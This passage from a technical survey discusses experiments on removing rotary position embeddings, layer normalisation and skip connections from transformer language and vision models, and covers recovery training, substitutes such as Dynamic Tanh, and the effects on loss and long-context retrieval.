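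Other experiments make it less likely that tuning explains the whole gap. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Those without rotary embeddings ended with a higher loss. Without them, the loss of one of the smaller designs jumped after tens of billions of tokens and never recovered. Changing the random seed didn't help. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the jumps come earlier, and lowering it tenfold gave a worse final loss. Query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys before an attention head compares them, removed the jumps but not the gap in loss.

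Khan and colleagues also found that models can learn with only a small share of each head's dimensions rotated. Models that rotated about 10% of them did about as well as models that rotated all of them, although a small gap appeared at a text length of 8,192 tokens. Rotating only two dimensions per head was not enough.

Other components can also supply token order. *RAT+* (2026) adds recurrence to attention, so information passes from one token to the next. With the same training settings, this model did as well or slightly better without positional embeddings, whereas models with attention alone often do slightly worse without them. Rotary embeddings may therefore be needed for learning only when nothing else in the model tracks order well.

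### Models that had already finished training

Gelberg and colleagues also removed rotary embeddings from published models. The smallest, a 360-million-parameter SmolLM, had been trained on 600 billion tokens. It regained over 95% of its performance on six multiple-choice benchmarks within 5 billion tokens of recovery training. Part of that performance could come from guessing, which would score about 33% on average. The original model scores 53.1%, so a model at 95% of that score has regained about 87% of the original's margin over guessing.

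With 120 billion tokens of recovery training, the average rose to 53.4%. This small lead over the original model doesn't show that removing the positional embeddings helped, because the original didn't get those extra tokens, which equal a fifth of its training. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM went from 60.25% to 60.62% with 20 billion tokens, or 2% of its original training.

They also gave Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens of recovery training and tested it on long texts. That is 0.5% of the 4 trillion tokens they say it was originally trained on, or 1% of the 2 trillion usually given for Llama 2.

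The longer recovery runs on the 360-million-parameter model also used query-key normalisation. In a separate test at a learning rate of 0.001, training became unstable without it, and the final loss was 6.33 rather than 2.50. At 0.0003, it made almost no difference (2.56 with, 2.53 without). The normalisation therefore allows a higher learning rate, but the model can recover without it.

### Longer texts

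The practical reason for removing rotary embeddings is to let models handle longer texts than they trained on. SmolLM trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, over which its slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by 0.27 radians. In a text eight times as long, the same pair turns by up to 2.2 radians, which never occurred in training. Methods such as YaRN slow the rotations to keep the angles within the range seen in training. According to Gelberg and colleagues, this changes where content-matching heads attend when the relevant tokens are far apart.

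In the test, the models had to retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. The table gives SmolLM's success rate, in per cent, without any training on longer texts.

| Text length, relative to training | YaRN | LongRoPE2 (another scaling method) | Rotary embeddings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 48.25 | 44.20 | 74.92 |
| 4× | 25.62 | 26.20 | 55.00 |
| 8× | 12.18 | 16.45 | 52.20 |

The larger models improved too. On three question-answering and summarisation tasks, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM averaged 21.5 after removal, compared with 18.5 for the better of two scaling methods. Llama 2 averaged 26.1, compared with 21.9. But the advantage depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Across all of LongBench, the collection these tasks come from, the smaller SmolLM scored 13.8 after removal and 13.1 with YaRN. The models without rotary embeddings also used a single multiplier for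 their attention scores, tuned on held-out text of the target length.

Tests that ask a model to find a hidden number may also favour models without positional embeddings. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) leaves its two retrieval tests out of its main benchmark because they are the only ones on which removing positional information helps a lot. Half-billion-parameter models show a similar gain at twice the training length. When asked for one of several hidden numbers, the model trained without positional embeddings found it 36.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the model that lost them late in training and 19.4% for the best rotary model. Much of the gain on long texts seems to come simply from not having rotary embeddings at the end of training.

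Unfamiliar angles are probably not the only reason rotary models generalise badly. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained eight-layer models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. They then tested other delays without lengthening the context, so the rotary model's angles stayed within the training range. The rotary model still performed worst at the new delays, and the model without positional embeddings performed best. The tasks are synthetic, and the main results show the best of five runs.

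*Key-Value Means* (2026) reports that the longer a model without positional embeddings trains at a fixed text length, the worse it does on longer texts. The paper suggests that the model learns to infer absolute positions and comes to rely on them. If this also happens when the embeddings are removed after training, a long period of recovery training could undo some of the benefit.

No independent group appears to have repeated Gelberg and colleagues' full comparison on an ordinary transformer. Shravan (2026) came closest in *Reversible Foundations*, removing the main rotary embeddings from a 9-billion-parameter model partway through training. The loss rose by about 0.12 nats and soon recovered. That model has a recurrent component that processes tokens in order, so it was probably an easy case. Shravan didn't test it on texts longer than its training length.

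### Why a tiny model failed to recover

These results seem to conflict with the experiment on associative recall by Yang and colleagues. Their tiny transformer learned to work without its positional bias when they faded the bias out gradually, but not when they removed it after a full training run and then trained further. When they restored the bias in the further-trained model, it scored 0.619, compared with 0.178 without the bias, so the extra training had left much of the solution that relied on the bias in place without building a good replacement. But Gelberg and colleagues removed rotary embeddings abruptly, and their half-billion-parameter model recovered within 2,000 steps.

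The number of steps can't explain the difference. Neither can the length of the extra training relative to the original run, which was 71% for the tiny model. The tiny model saw far fewer tokens, about 5 million compared with 2 billion, but the faded model succeeded with the same batch size and the same number of steps after the bias was gone.

A missing causal mask is also an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues don't say whether their model has one, but the faded model did well with no bias. It must have had some other source of order, because otherwise it couldn't have matched each key with the value that followed it.

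The two experiments also differ in that one removed a learned bias and the other removed rotary embeddings. A head can rely entirely on a learned bias without using its queries and keys, and removing the bias then leaves nothing useful. Removing rotary embeddings leaves the queries and keys in place. At a distance of 100 tokens, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions has turned by only 0.013 radians, so a head that matches content with the slow pairs should work almost as before. Recovery training then mainly has to repair the heads that attend by position.

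The number of layers may also matter. Yang and colleagues appear to have tried further training after removal only in the two-layer model. If the mask is that model's only source of order once the bias is removed, no first-layer head can attend to the previous token. The usual induction circuit requires this step to add information about each key to the value that follows it, so the model would need a different solution.

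One possible solution uses a first-layer head that attends equally to all tokens so far, and so averages them. A key at position 5 then makes up 1/6 of the average at position 6, 1/8 at position 8 and 1/20 at position 20. A second-layer head can attend to the value whose average contains the largest share of the queried key, which is the value right after it. Nobody has checked whether the faded models do this. A model with 24 layers doesn't need to, because it can rebuild previous-token heads in its second layer or above.

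Small models without positional embeddings have trouble on other synthetic tasks too. When Nevermann and Gros made their eight-layer models narrower, the ones without positional embeddings struggled even with delays they had trained on, while the others were much more stable. In *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a three-layer transformer without positional embeddings never rose above chance on a memory task.

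Finally, a language model with damaged positional heads can still predict many tokens of ordinary text fairly well, and its errors on the rest provide a useful training signal. In the recall task, by contrast, removing the bias left the model no better than one that never had it. Training rotary models of different depths on associative recall and then removing the embeddings would help separate the effects of depth and task from those of embedding type.

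## Layer normalisation removed after training

Researchers have also removed layer normalisation from trained language models, though not as easily as rotary embeddings. Removing it everywhere at once breaks GPT-2, and further training doesn't repair it. If researchers remove it gradually, the model predicts ordinary text almost as well as before, but it can do much worse on unusual text. Training without normalisation from the start tends to fail unless something else keeps the activations in range.

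### How normalisation controls scale

For a vector $x$ with $H$ entries, layer normalisation computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h x_h, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_h (x_h - \mu)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, with one number each per entry, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. RMSNorm, a variant in Llama and many other current models, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

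The vector (3, 1, −1, −3) has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.24, so layer normalisation turns it into (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) before applying the learned scale and shift. The vector (30, 10, −10, −30) gives the same output. The next component therefore receives a vector of the same size however large the residual stream has become. An entry of the larger vector has to change ten times as much to have the same effect, so the gradient passed back through the normalisation is a tenth as large. Stop-gradient tests by Xu and colleagues suggested that in translation models most of the benefit of layer normalisation comes from its effects on the gradient.

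Dividing by $\sigma$ is the only step of layer normalisation that the neighbouring weights can't absorb, because $\sigma$ is different for every token. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift are fixed operations, so the following weight matrix and its bias can absorb them. To remove layer normalisation from a trained model, researchers replace $\sigma$ with a constant.

### Why its position affects warm-up

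Post-norm models, like the 2017 transformer, normalise after each addition. Pre-norm models normalise the input of each part and add one final normalisation before the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \text{LN}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\text{LN}(x)).$$

Post-norm models usually need a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate starts very low and rises gradually. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traced this need to large gradients near the model's output at the start of training.

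A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the entries of the residual stream start with a variance of 1, and each of 24 parts adds an independent output with a variance of 1. In a pre-norm model the variance grows to 25, so the final normalisation divides by 5, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor in the backward pass. In a post-norm model every normalisation resets the variance to 1, so the last one receives a variance of 2 and divides by about 1.4. The last part therefore gets a gradient about 3.5 times as large as in the pre-norm model, and this ratio increases with depth.

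Such gradients can make the first steps unstable when the learning rate is high. Xiong and colleagues found that pre-norm models could train without warm-up on all the tasks they tried.

However, large gradients may not be the direct cause. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a later explanation, in which the output of a post-norm model depends more on the branches $F(x)$, so the same small change in the weights changes the output more. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that pre-norm helps most in deep models. Both designs contain essentially the same components, so the effect of normalisation on training depends a lot on where it is placed.

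### Removing it from GPT-2

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models want to remove normalisation because $\sigma$ depends on the whole residual stream, which makes the effect of one head on the output depend on what every other component has added. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, started from the observation that $\sigma$ hardly varies between tokens, except at the first position and at end-of-text markers, so a constant might be able to replace it.

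When he fixed $\sigma$ in every layer of GPT-2 small at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. When he fixed it in one layer at a time and fine-tuned in between, the loss jumped and then recovered. His best model reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's original training data, compared with 2.966 for a model he fine-tuned for the same length of time with normalisation kept.

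Heimersheim and four co-authors then extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replace each normalisation with

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over tokens, frozen at the moment of removal. They treat the normalisation before attention as two separate blocks, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because this made fine-tuning more stable. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so it has 145 blocks to remove, including the final one. They first remove the blocks before the feed-forward parts, from the bottom layer to the top, then those for the queries and keys, then those for the values, and last the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL the first removal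 comes at step 50 and the last at step 722. There are four to six steps between removals, and each step covers about half a million tokens.

The first token of a text causes particular trouble. In GPT-2 Medium its vector grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. If the model divides it by a constant that suits the other tokens, the next component receives a vector almost ten times too long. Baroni and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss that keeps the scales even:

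$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_t \left[ (\sigma_t - \hat\sigma)^2 \right].$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the residual stream at position $t$, just before the final normalisation, and $\hat\sigma$ is its average over the batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-text markers. After fine-tuning, the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium has a length of only 300 to 500. This vector also shrank in runs without the auxiliary loss, but those runs worked for GPT-2 Small and failed for larger models.

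On OpenWebText, GPT-2 XL without normalisation has a loss of 2.5052, compared with 2.4799 for a control model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalisation kept. The original GPT-2 XL has a loss of 2.5567, so comparing against it would wrongly suggest that removing normalisation helps. The table shows how much higher the loss is without normalisation than in the control, in nats. The Pile is more varied than OpenWebText, and the filtered version leaves out sequences with any token that never occurs in OpenWebText.

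| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered | The Pile, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.017 | 127.8 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control. Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation gives a small but lasting benefit. The auxiliary loss could have caused some of the gap, though, since the control trained without it.

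### Does GPT-2 really not need it?

The last entry in the table comes from a mean loss of 130.2 on the unfiltered Pile. The median loss per token is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, and three of the 10,000 sequences cause the high mean. They contain characters such as tabs and page breaks in combinations that did not appear during fine-tuning, and on some tokens the loss reaches 5 million nats. These three sequences add roughly 1.3 billion nats to the total loss over the 10.2 million test tokens, and all the others add about 25 million.

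A model with a final normalisation can't fail this badly, because the normalised vector always has the same length before the learned scale and shift, which bounds every token's score and therefore the loss. With a constant in place of $\sigma$, an unfamiliar input can produce a vector of any length and scores of any size. GPT-2 Large seems to have a milder form of the same problem, since its gap is 0.127 on the unfiltered Pile but only 0.009 on the filtered version.

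The models without normalisation are also overconfident on ordinary text. In GPT-2 Medium the average entropy of the predictions, which is lower when the model is more certain, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. (The original model's error was 0.0019 or 0.019. The paper gives the first number with a confidence interval that fits only the second.)

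One cause of the overconfidence is that certain neurons in the last feed-forward part can no longer lower the model's confidence. These confidence neurons barely favour any token over another, but they lengthen the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a larger $\sigma$ and shrinks all the scores. If two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88%. Halving both scores lowers this to 73%. With a constant divisor the neurons can't have this effect, and mean-ablating the three strongest no longer changed the loss. Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes contribute, because the overconfidence is so large.

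I think the title *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* is too strong. Before recovery training, GPT-2 can't work without normalisation. After recovery training, it comes close to the original model on familiar text, but its loss is slightly higher, so by the definition used here normalisation is still needed for prediction to a small degree. Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 is about what would result from shrinking a 117-million-parameter model to 93 million, and he didn't expect anyone to remove normalisation from a production model. The experiments cover only one family of models, from 2019, and needed a lot of tuning. The removals had to be spaced carefully to keep training from failing, and gradients sometimes exploded when the normalisation blocks for the values were removed.

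A separate project gives some evidence that removing normalisation raises the loss only slightly. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisations from a model about the size of GPT-2 small that uses sparsemax, a substitute for softmax that can give exactly zero attention to a position. The loss rose by 0.0087. However, this compares the model before and after another 1.3 billion tokens of training, which may have lowered the loss, so removal itself may raise it by more.

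### Fading it out through a gate

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out many normalisations together instead of removing them one by one. For RMSNorm, each one becomes

$$g \, \frac{h}{r(h)} \odot \gamma \; + \; (1 - g)\, c \, h \odot \tilde\gamma ,$$

where $h$ is the input vector, $r(h)$ is its root mean square and $g$ is a gate shared by all the layers. The gate stays at 1 during warm-up and then falls smoothly to 0. At the start of the fade, $\tilde\gamma$ is a copy of $\gamma$, and $c$ is the constant that brings the second term as close as possible to the first, measured by squared error. For two tokens with root mean squares of 1 and 2 and equal learned scales, $c$ is 0.6. When the gate reaches 0, only a fixed scaling is left, and the next weight matrix can absorb it. In a 30-million-parameter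 model, this made text generation up to 1.18 times as fast.

Kanavalau and colleagues first applied the method during pre-training, on short stories in simple English. The models had eight layers and between 1 and 30 million parameters, with six seeds per size. Fading out every normalisation except the final one raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%. At 30 million parameters, it rose from 1.277 to 1.286. These models therefore ended up close to ordinary ones, even though normalisation was at full strength for only the first 5% of training before the fade. When the final normalisation faded out too, the loss rose by 0.8 to 1.8%, after they excluded one failed run at 9 million parameters.

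The final normalisation turned out to have its own function, which is to fix the scale of the last vector before the unembedding matrix. Without it, training can lower the loss by stretching that vector, which would have no effect if the vector were then normalised. Suppose the right token has a score of 2 and its only competitor has 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. If the vector doubles in length, the scores become 4 and 2 and the loss falls to 0.13, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. In general, if the right token leads by a margin $m$ and has probability $p$, stretching the vector by a small fraction $\epsilon$ lowers the loss by at least about $\epsilon (1-p)\, m$.

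In runs without a final normalisation, the scores grew rapidly. Kanavalau and colleagues call the final normalisation an anchor of scale and replace it with a penalty, $\lambda (s(h) - s_{\text{target}})^2$, where $s(h)$ measures the size of the last vector and the target is its average size at the end of warm-up. The penalty suppressed most of the growth. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues restrains growth less because its target is the current batch's average. It keeps vector sizes similar across positions, but they can all grow together.

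For GPT-2, they reused most of the settings from the earlier experiments. The losses below are on OpenWebText.

| Model | Normalisation kept | Removed block by block | Faded out except for the final one | Faded out completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

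The fade does as well as removal block by block, and it is simpler. GPT-2 XL also avoided the catastrophic failure on the unfiltered Pile. Its loss was 2.53 with the final normalisation and 2.65 without it, compared with 2.47 for the control. But keeping the final normalisation doesn't solve every problem with unusual text. GPT-2 Large kept it and had a loss of 2.79 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 2.62 for the control.

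### Training without normalisation from the start

None of these GPT-2 experiments included a model that divided by a constant from its first training step, so they can't show whether normalisation is needed for learning. The nearest test used ViT-B, a transformer that classifies photographs. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced each normalisation in ViT-B with a learned scaling $\alpha x$ and kept the usual training settings. Accuracy reached 61.0% before training diverged, compared with 82.3% for the same model with layer normalisation.

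Retuning might have kept that run from failing. In another comparison, Zhu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method. Two of the methods, Fixup and SkipInit, rely on special starting values. A third, σReparam, limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

| How ViT-B controls scale | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 82.3% |
| Fixup | 77.2% |
| SkipInit | 74.1% |
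| σReparam | 82.5% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 82.8% |

Good starting values were not enough here, even with a retuned learning rate. σReparam worked. It limits the weights, so it doesn't have to compute anything from the activations during prediction, and the trained network can store the resulting matrices like any others. This classifier therefore needed something to control scale throughout training, but the finished model didn't need to normalise its activations.

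*AERO* (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch with neither layer normalisation nor the usual non-linear functions in its feed-forward parts. The model collapsed and its loss became undefined. Normalising the weights instead of the activations prevented the collapse. *ReLU's Revival* (2024) found that language models without normalisation trained more stably and predicted better with ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, than with the smoother GELU. Training also broke down sooner when the non-linear function reduced negative inputs less.

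Dynamic Tanh, the last method in the table, replaces each normalisation with

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta ,$$

where $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer. The idea came from plotting the inputs of trained normalisation layers against their outputs. For a single token the points lie on a straight line, but tokens with widely spread entries have flatter lines, so all the points together form an S-shaped curve like that of tanh. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.10 and an entry of 50 becomes 1.0. About 99% of the entries fall in the nearly straight middle of the curve, and the function mainly squashes the rest. During training $\alpha$ follows the inverse of the activations' standard deviation, so it takes over part of the work of $\sigma$ for the layer as a whole.

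Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The final training losses were 1.60, 1.54, 1.50 and 1.45 with Dynamic Tanh, and 1.59, 1.53, 1.50 and 1.45 with RMSNorm. At each size, the two versions had the same average score on 15 benchmarks to three decimal places. Dynamic Tanh also did about as well as normalisation in models of images, speech and DNA, but it did less well as a replacement for batch normalisation in older image networks. Language models needed careful starting values for $\alpha$, with lower ones for wider models, and an extra learned scale after the embedding. These adjustments are legitimate because the experiment tests whether models can be trained without normalisation.

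If a substitute like this works, learning needs an effect of normalisation that other operations can also produce. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tried to identify that effect by training ViT-B with many different curves in place of normalisation. The straight line $x$ again failed, but the same line cut off at −1 and 1 reached 82.2%. Curves that kept rising also worked if they rose slowly enough. The model still trained with $\ln(x^2 + 1)$, with the sign of $x$ restored, but with $x^{2/3}$ it produced large gradients early on and diverged. The best curves were roughly centred on zero, responded to small inputs and never reversed direction. Limiting extreme values therefore seems to be essential, but measuring each token's standard deviation does not.

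Chen and colleagues' best curve, Derf, uses the error function, which is also S-shaped, and reached 82.8%. Their language test, on a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, was much smaller than the LLaMA runs. Derf matched layer normalisation at a validation loss of 2.94, and Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97. In every model they checked, normalisation gave the lowest loss on the training data, so they attribute Derf's advantage outside the language test to better generalisation. Large language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so they may benefit less from this. The two papers share two authors, including the lead author of the first.

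Later papers raise concerns about Dynamic Tanh. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) analyses how gradients grow through the layers and concludes that functions like tanh can make training more sensitive to starting values and architecture. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, describe Dynamic Tanh as fragile in deep models. Their replacement keeps the tanh but measures the activations to keep them within its useful range. Each block uses one exact measurement and one approximation, which restores some of the computation that Dynamic Tanh had removed.

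*Towards Verifiable Transformers* provides the closest comparison in a language model between training with a substitute for layer normalisation and removing layer normalisation later. A model trained from scratch with a substitute called BandNorm had a final loss 0.112 nats higher than the model that was trained with layer normalisation and then had it removed. The difference may be due more to BandNorm than to using a substitute in general, and the model whose normalisation was removed also received extra training.

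Tests on small models can also fail to reveal a bad substitute for normalisation. *MXNorm* (2026) estimates each vector's size from numbers that the hardware's low-precision format already provides. Two versions of the estimate differed little in small models. In models with 8 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, one version matched RMSNorm, with a training loss of 2.126 compared with RMSNorm's 2.132, while the other ended at 2.175.

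## Skip connections in training and in the trained model

Skip connections keep the vectors at different positions in a transformer distinct. Layer normalisation gives every vector a standard length, but it can't keep them distinct. Ordinary training fails or nearly fails without skip connections, although researchers have recently trained transformers without them by changing the starting values and the optimiser. Removing skip connections from a trained model looks harder, because most layers can't reproduce on their own what they compute together with their skip connection.

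### How attention makes tokens alike

An attention head outputs weighted averages. If two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the outputs are 0.4 and 0.6. A second layer with the same weights gives 0.48 and 0.52. Repeated attention therefore pulls the vectors at all positions towards a single vector. A matrix with these vectors as its rows approaches rank one, so researchers call this rank collapse.

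*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proved that the collapse can be much faster than in this example. Let $r$ measure how far the vectors are from being identical. In a stack of attention layers with one head each, and with neither skip connections nor feed-forward parts, each layer satisfies

$$r_{\ell+1} \le c \, r_\ell^{\,3},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weights. With $c = 1$ and a starting value of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. After $L$ layers the starting value appears to the power $3^L$, which makes the collapse doubly exponential in depth. (If the vectors start so far apart that $c\,r^2$ exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing.)

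To see why $r$ is cubed, we can write the vector at position $i$ as $m + e_i$, where $m$ is common to all positions and $e_i$ has a size of at most $r$. Two positions get different outputs only if their attention weights differ. The only part of the scores that makes the weights differ between positions is $e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K e_j$, which is of order $r^2$. These weights multiply values that differ by only about $r$, so the outputs differ by about $r^3$. This argument assumes that every position can attend to every other. With a causal mask, even uniform attention gives each position a different average, so the collapse need not be this fast.

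Collapse also blocks learning because the queries and keys receive no gradient once all the vectors are identical. The same thing happens when a model without positional embeddings reads a single repeated token.

With skip connections, one route through the network bypasses every attention layer. The original vectors reach the top by this route and remain as different from one another as they were at the bottom.

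### Why attention depends on its skip more than the feed-forward part does

Training can become difficult long before the vectors become identical. The condition number $\kappa$ of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, which measures how much more the matrix stretches vectors in its most stretched direction than in its least stretched one. When $\kappa$ is high, gradient descent needs a small learning rate to stay stable in the steep directions, so it hardly moves in the others.

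Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Always Skip Attention*, argue that attention is unusually badly conditioned. They analyse a simplified version without the softmax, whose output is $X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top X W_V$, where the rows of $X$ are the token vectors. Since $X$ appears three times, their bound is

$$\kappa(X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top X W_V) \le C \, \kappa(X)^3 .$$

For a feed-forward part without its non-linear function, $X$ appears only once, and the bound is proportional to $\kappa(X)$. If $\kappa(X)$ is 10 and the constants are 1, the bounds are 1,000 for attention and 10 for the feed-forward part.

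An upper bound shows only that attention may be badly conditioned, so the measurements are better evidence. In a small trained vision transformer, attention outputs had condition numbers of up to about a million without the skip connection and around a thousand with it. Feed-forward outputs stayed around a thousand in both cases.

A skip connection can improve conditioning because it adds 1 to the factor by which attention scales each direction. Suppose attention multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.001, a ratio of 1,000. Adding the input back changes the factors to 2 and 1.001, a ratio of about 2. The paper's proof assumes that attention never reverses a direction. If the second factor were −0.999, adding the input would change it to 0.001, and the skip connection would make the conditioning worse.

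In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connect conditioning to the speed of training. For a one-layer transformer without normalisation and with suitable starting values, they prove that each step multiplies the loss by at most $1 - \mu\alpha$, where $\mu$ is the learning rate. Their lower bound on $\alpha$ shrinks with the smallest singular value of the matrix that enters the feed-forward part. If attention is uniform and there is no skip connection, that singular value is zero and the bound no longer guarantees that the loss falls. The one-layer model did converge more slowly without skip connections in their experiment, though the theory doesn't prove that training stalls.

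Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues also trained the small vision transformer with one kind of skip missing from every layer. On the CIFAR-10 image set, removing the skips around attention lowered accuracy by about 22%, compared with 2% for the skips around the feed-forward parts. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the model without attention skips diverged after 30 epochs. In ConvMixer, a similar network that uses convolutions instead of attention, removing the skips changed accuracy by less than 0.2%.

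### Partial removal in language models

*A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (Babariya, 2026) found the same asymmetry in GPT-style models. The smaller models predict Shakespeare's text character by character and the larger ones predict web text token by token, so the two columns of losses aren't comparable.

| Skip connections kept | Loss, 10 million parameters | Loss, 124 million parameters |
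|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.50 | 4.58 |
| Around attention only | 1.58 | 6.04 |
| Around feed-forward parts only | 3.35 | 7.57 |
| Neither | 3.36 | 7.58 |

Keeping only the feed-forward skips was hardly better than keeping none. In the larger model, all five seeds with only attention skips did better than every seed with only feed-forward skips. But removing the feed-forward skips still did considerable harm at this size, and the results varied much more between seeds, from 5.66 to 6.51.

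In a separate experiment, Babariya kept the attention skips but limited how far back each attention layer could attend. The small model's loss was 2.49 when it could use only the current character, 1.57 with one previous character per layer, and 1.52, the best result, with four. The models without attention skips had a loss of 3.35, worse than the model limited to the current character. Rank collapse would produce this result, because a model with the same vector at every position has to make the same prediction everywhere. Babariya didn't measure the rank, though, so collapse is only a likely explanation.

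Babariya rejected one of the study's experiments as confounded. To test whether the starting scale of the weights mattered, Babariya multiplied the output of each part by a constant $g$ throughout training. The model with only attention skips reached 1.54 with $g = 2$, but the constant can't have caused this apparent recovery, because the loss curves for values of $g$ from 0.25 to 4 agreed to within 0.002. The optimiser, AdamW, adapts the step size for each weight, and according to Babariya this cancelled the constant within about 200 steps. A proper test has to change the starting weights themselves, as Babariya's corrected version did.

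The asymmetry was also hard to reproduce. In Babariya's first implementation, the small model with only attention skips did no better than the one with none. A second implementation gave 1.60 with three seeds, a repeat on different hardware gave 2.59 with a large spread, and a controlled set of eight seeds gave 1.58. The two implementations differ in several ways, and Babariya hasn't identified which difference matters or why the repeat failed. Babariya, an independent researcher working alone, used the same training settings with and without the skips. The direction of the result is fairly credible because it matches the vision experiments, but the sizes of the gaps could change with better settings.

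### Starting values that replace the skip

Retuning matters a lot here, because standard starting values suit a network with skip connections. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a standard transformer without skips remained stuck at a loss of about 7.5, and that changing how attention starts made it trainable. The change makes each token attend mainly to itself at first. One version replaces the attention matrix $A$ with

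$$\alpha I + \beta A ,$$

where $\alpha$ starts much larger than $\beta$. The term $\alpha I$ passes each token's own vector through the value and output matrices without mixing in any other token. If those matrices start out as rotations, this is very nearly a skip connection that has moved inside the attention layer.

According to later papers, a model trained this way needed about five times as many steps as one with skip connections to reach the same performance. With weighted skip connections added, it matched the standard model in the normal number of steps. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) tried an improved form of this attention and found that training with this change alone was still slower than with the ordinary attention skip.

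*Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attention formula and changes only the starting weights. Each head starts with matching query and key matrices, so the score between two tokens is roughly proportional to $x_i \cdot x_j$. After normalisation, all vectors have about the same length, so a vector's dot product with itself is larger than its dot product with any other. Each token therefore attends most strongly to itself at the first step, though training can change this. Vision transformers trained this way did better than strong baselines with skip connections on dense prediction tasks, such as labelling every pixel of an image.

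Ji, Martens and colleagues attribute the gain to richer representations. They argue that skip connections keep feeding early features into later layers, which disrupts the build-up from simple features to abstract ones. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) has a similar motivation but redesigns attention itself, with starting values that provably keep its derivatives well conditioned. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) removes the skips from the encoder of an image generator and again starts the queries and keys from the same weights. These papers treat skips as an aid to training that weakens the finished network, and the results on dense prediction give that view some support in vision.

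### Residual-free language models

The initialisation from *Cutting the Skip* reportedly struggles in networks with more than 12 layers. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained language models with 24 layers by combining three measures:

- They started the weight matrices as scaled orthogonal matrices, which rotate vectors without distorting them.
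- They used KL Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales the gradient of a whole weight matrix instead of treating each weight separately.
- They multiplied the attention scores in layer $\ell$ by $\beta^{-\ell}$, with $\beta$ above 1, so that deeper layers spread their attention more evenly than they otherwise would.

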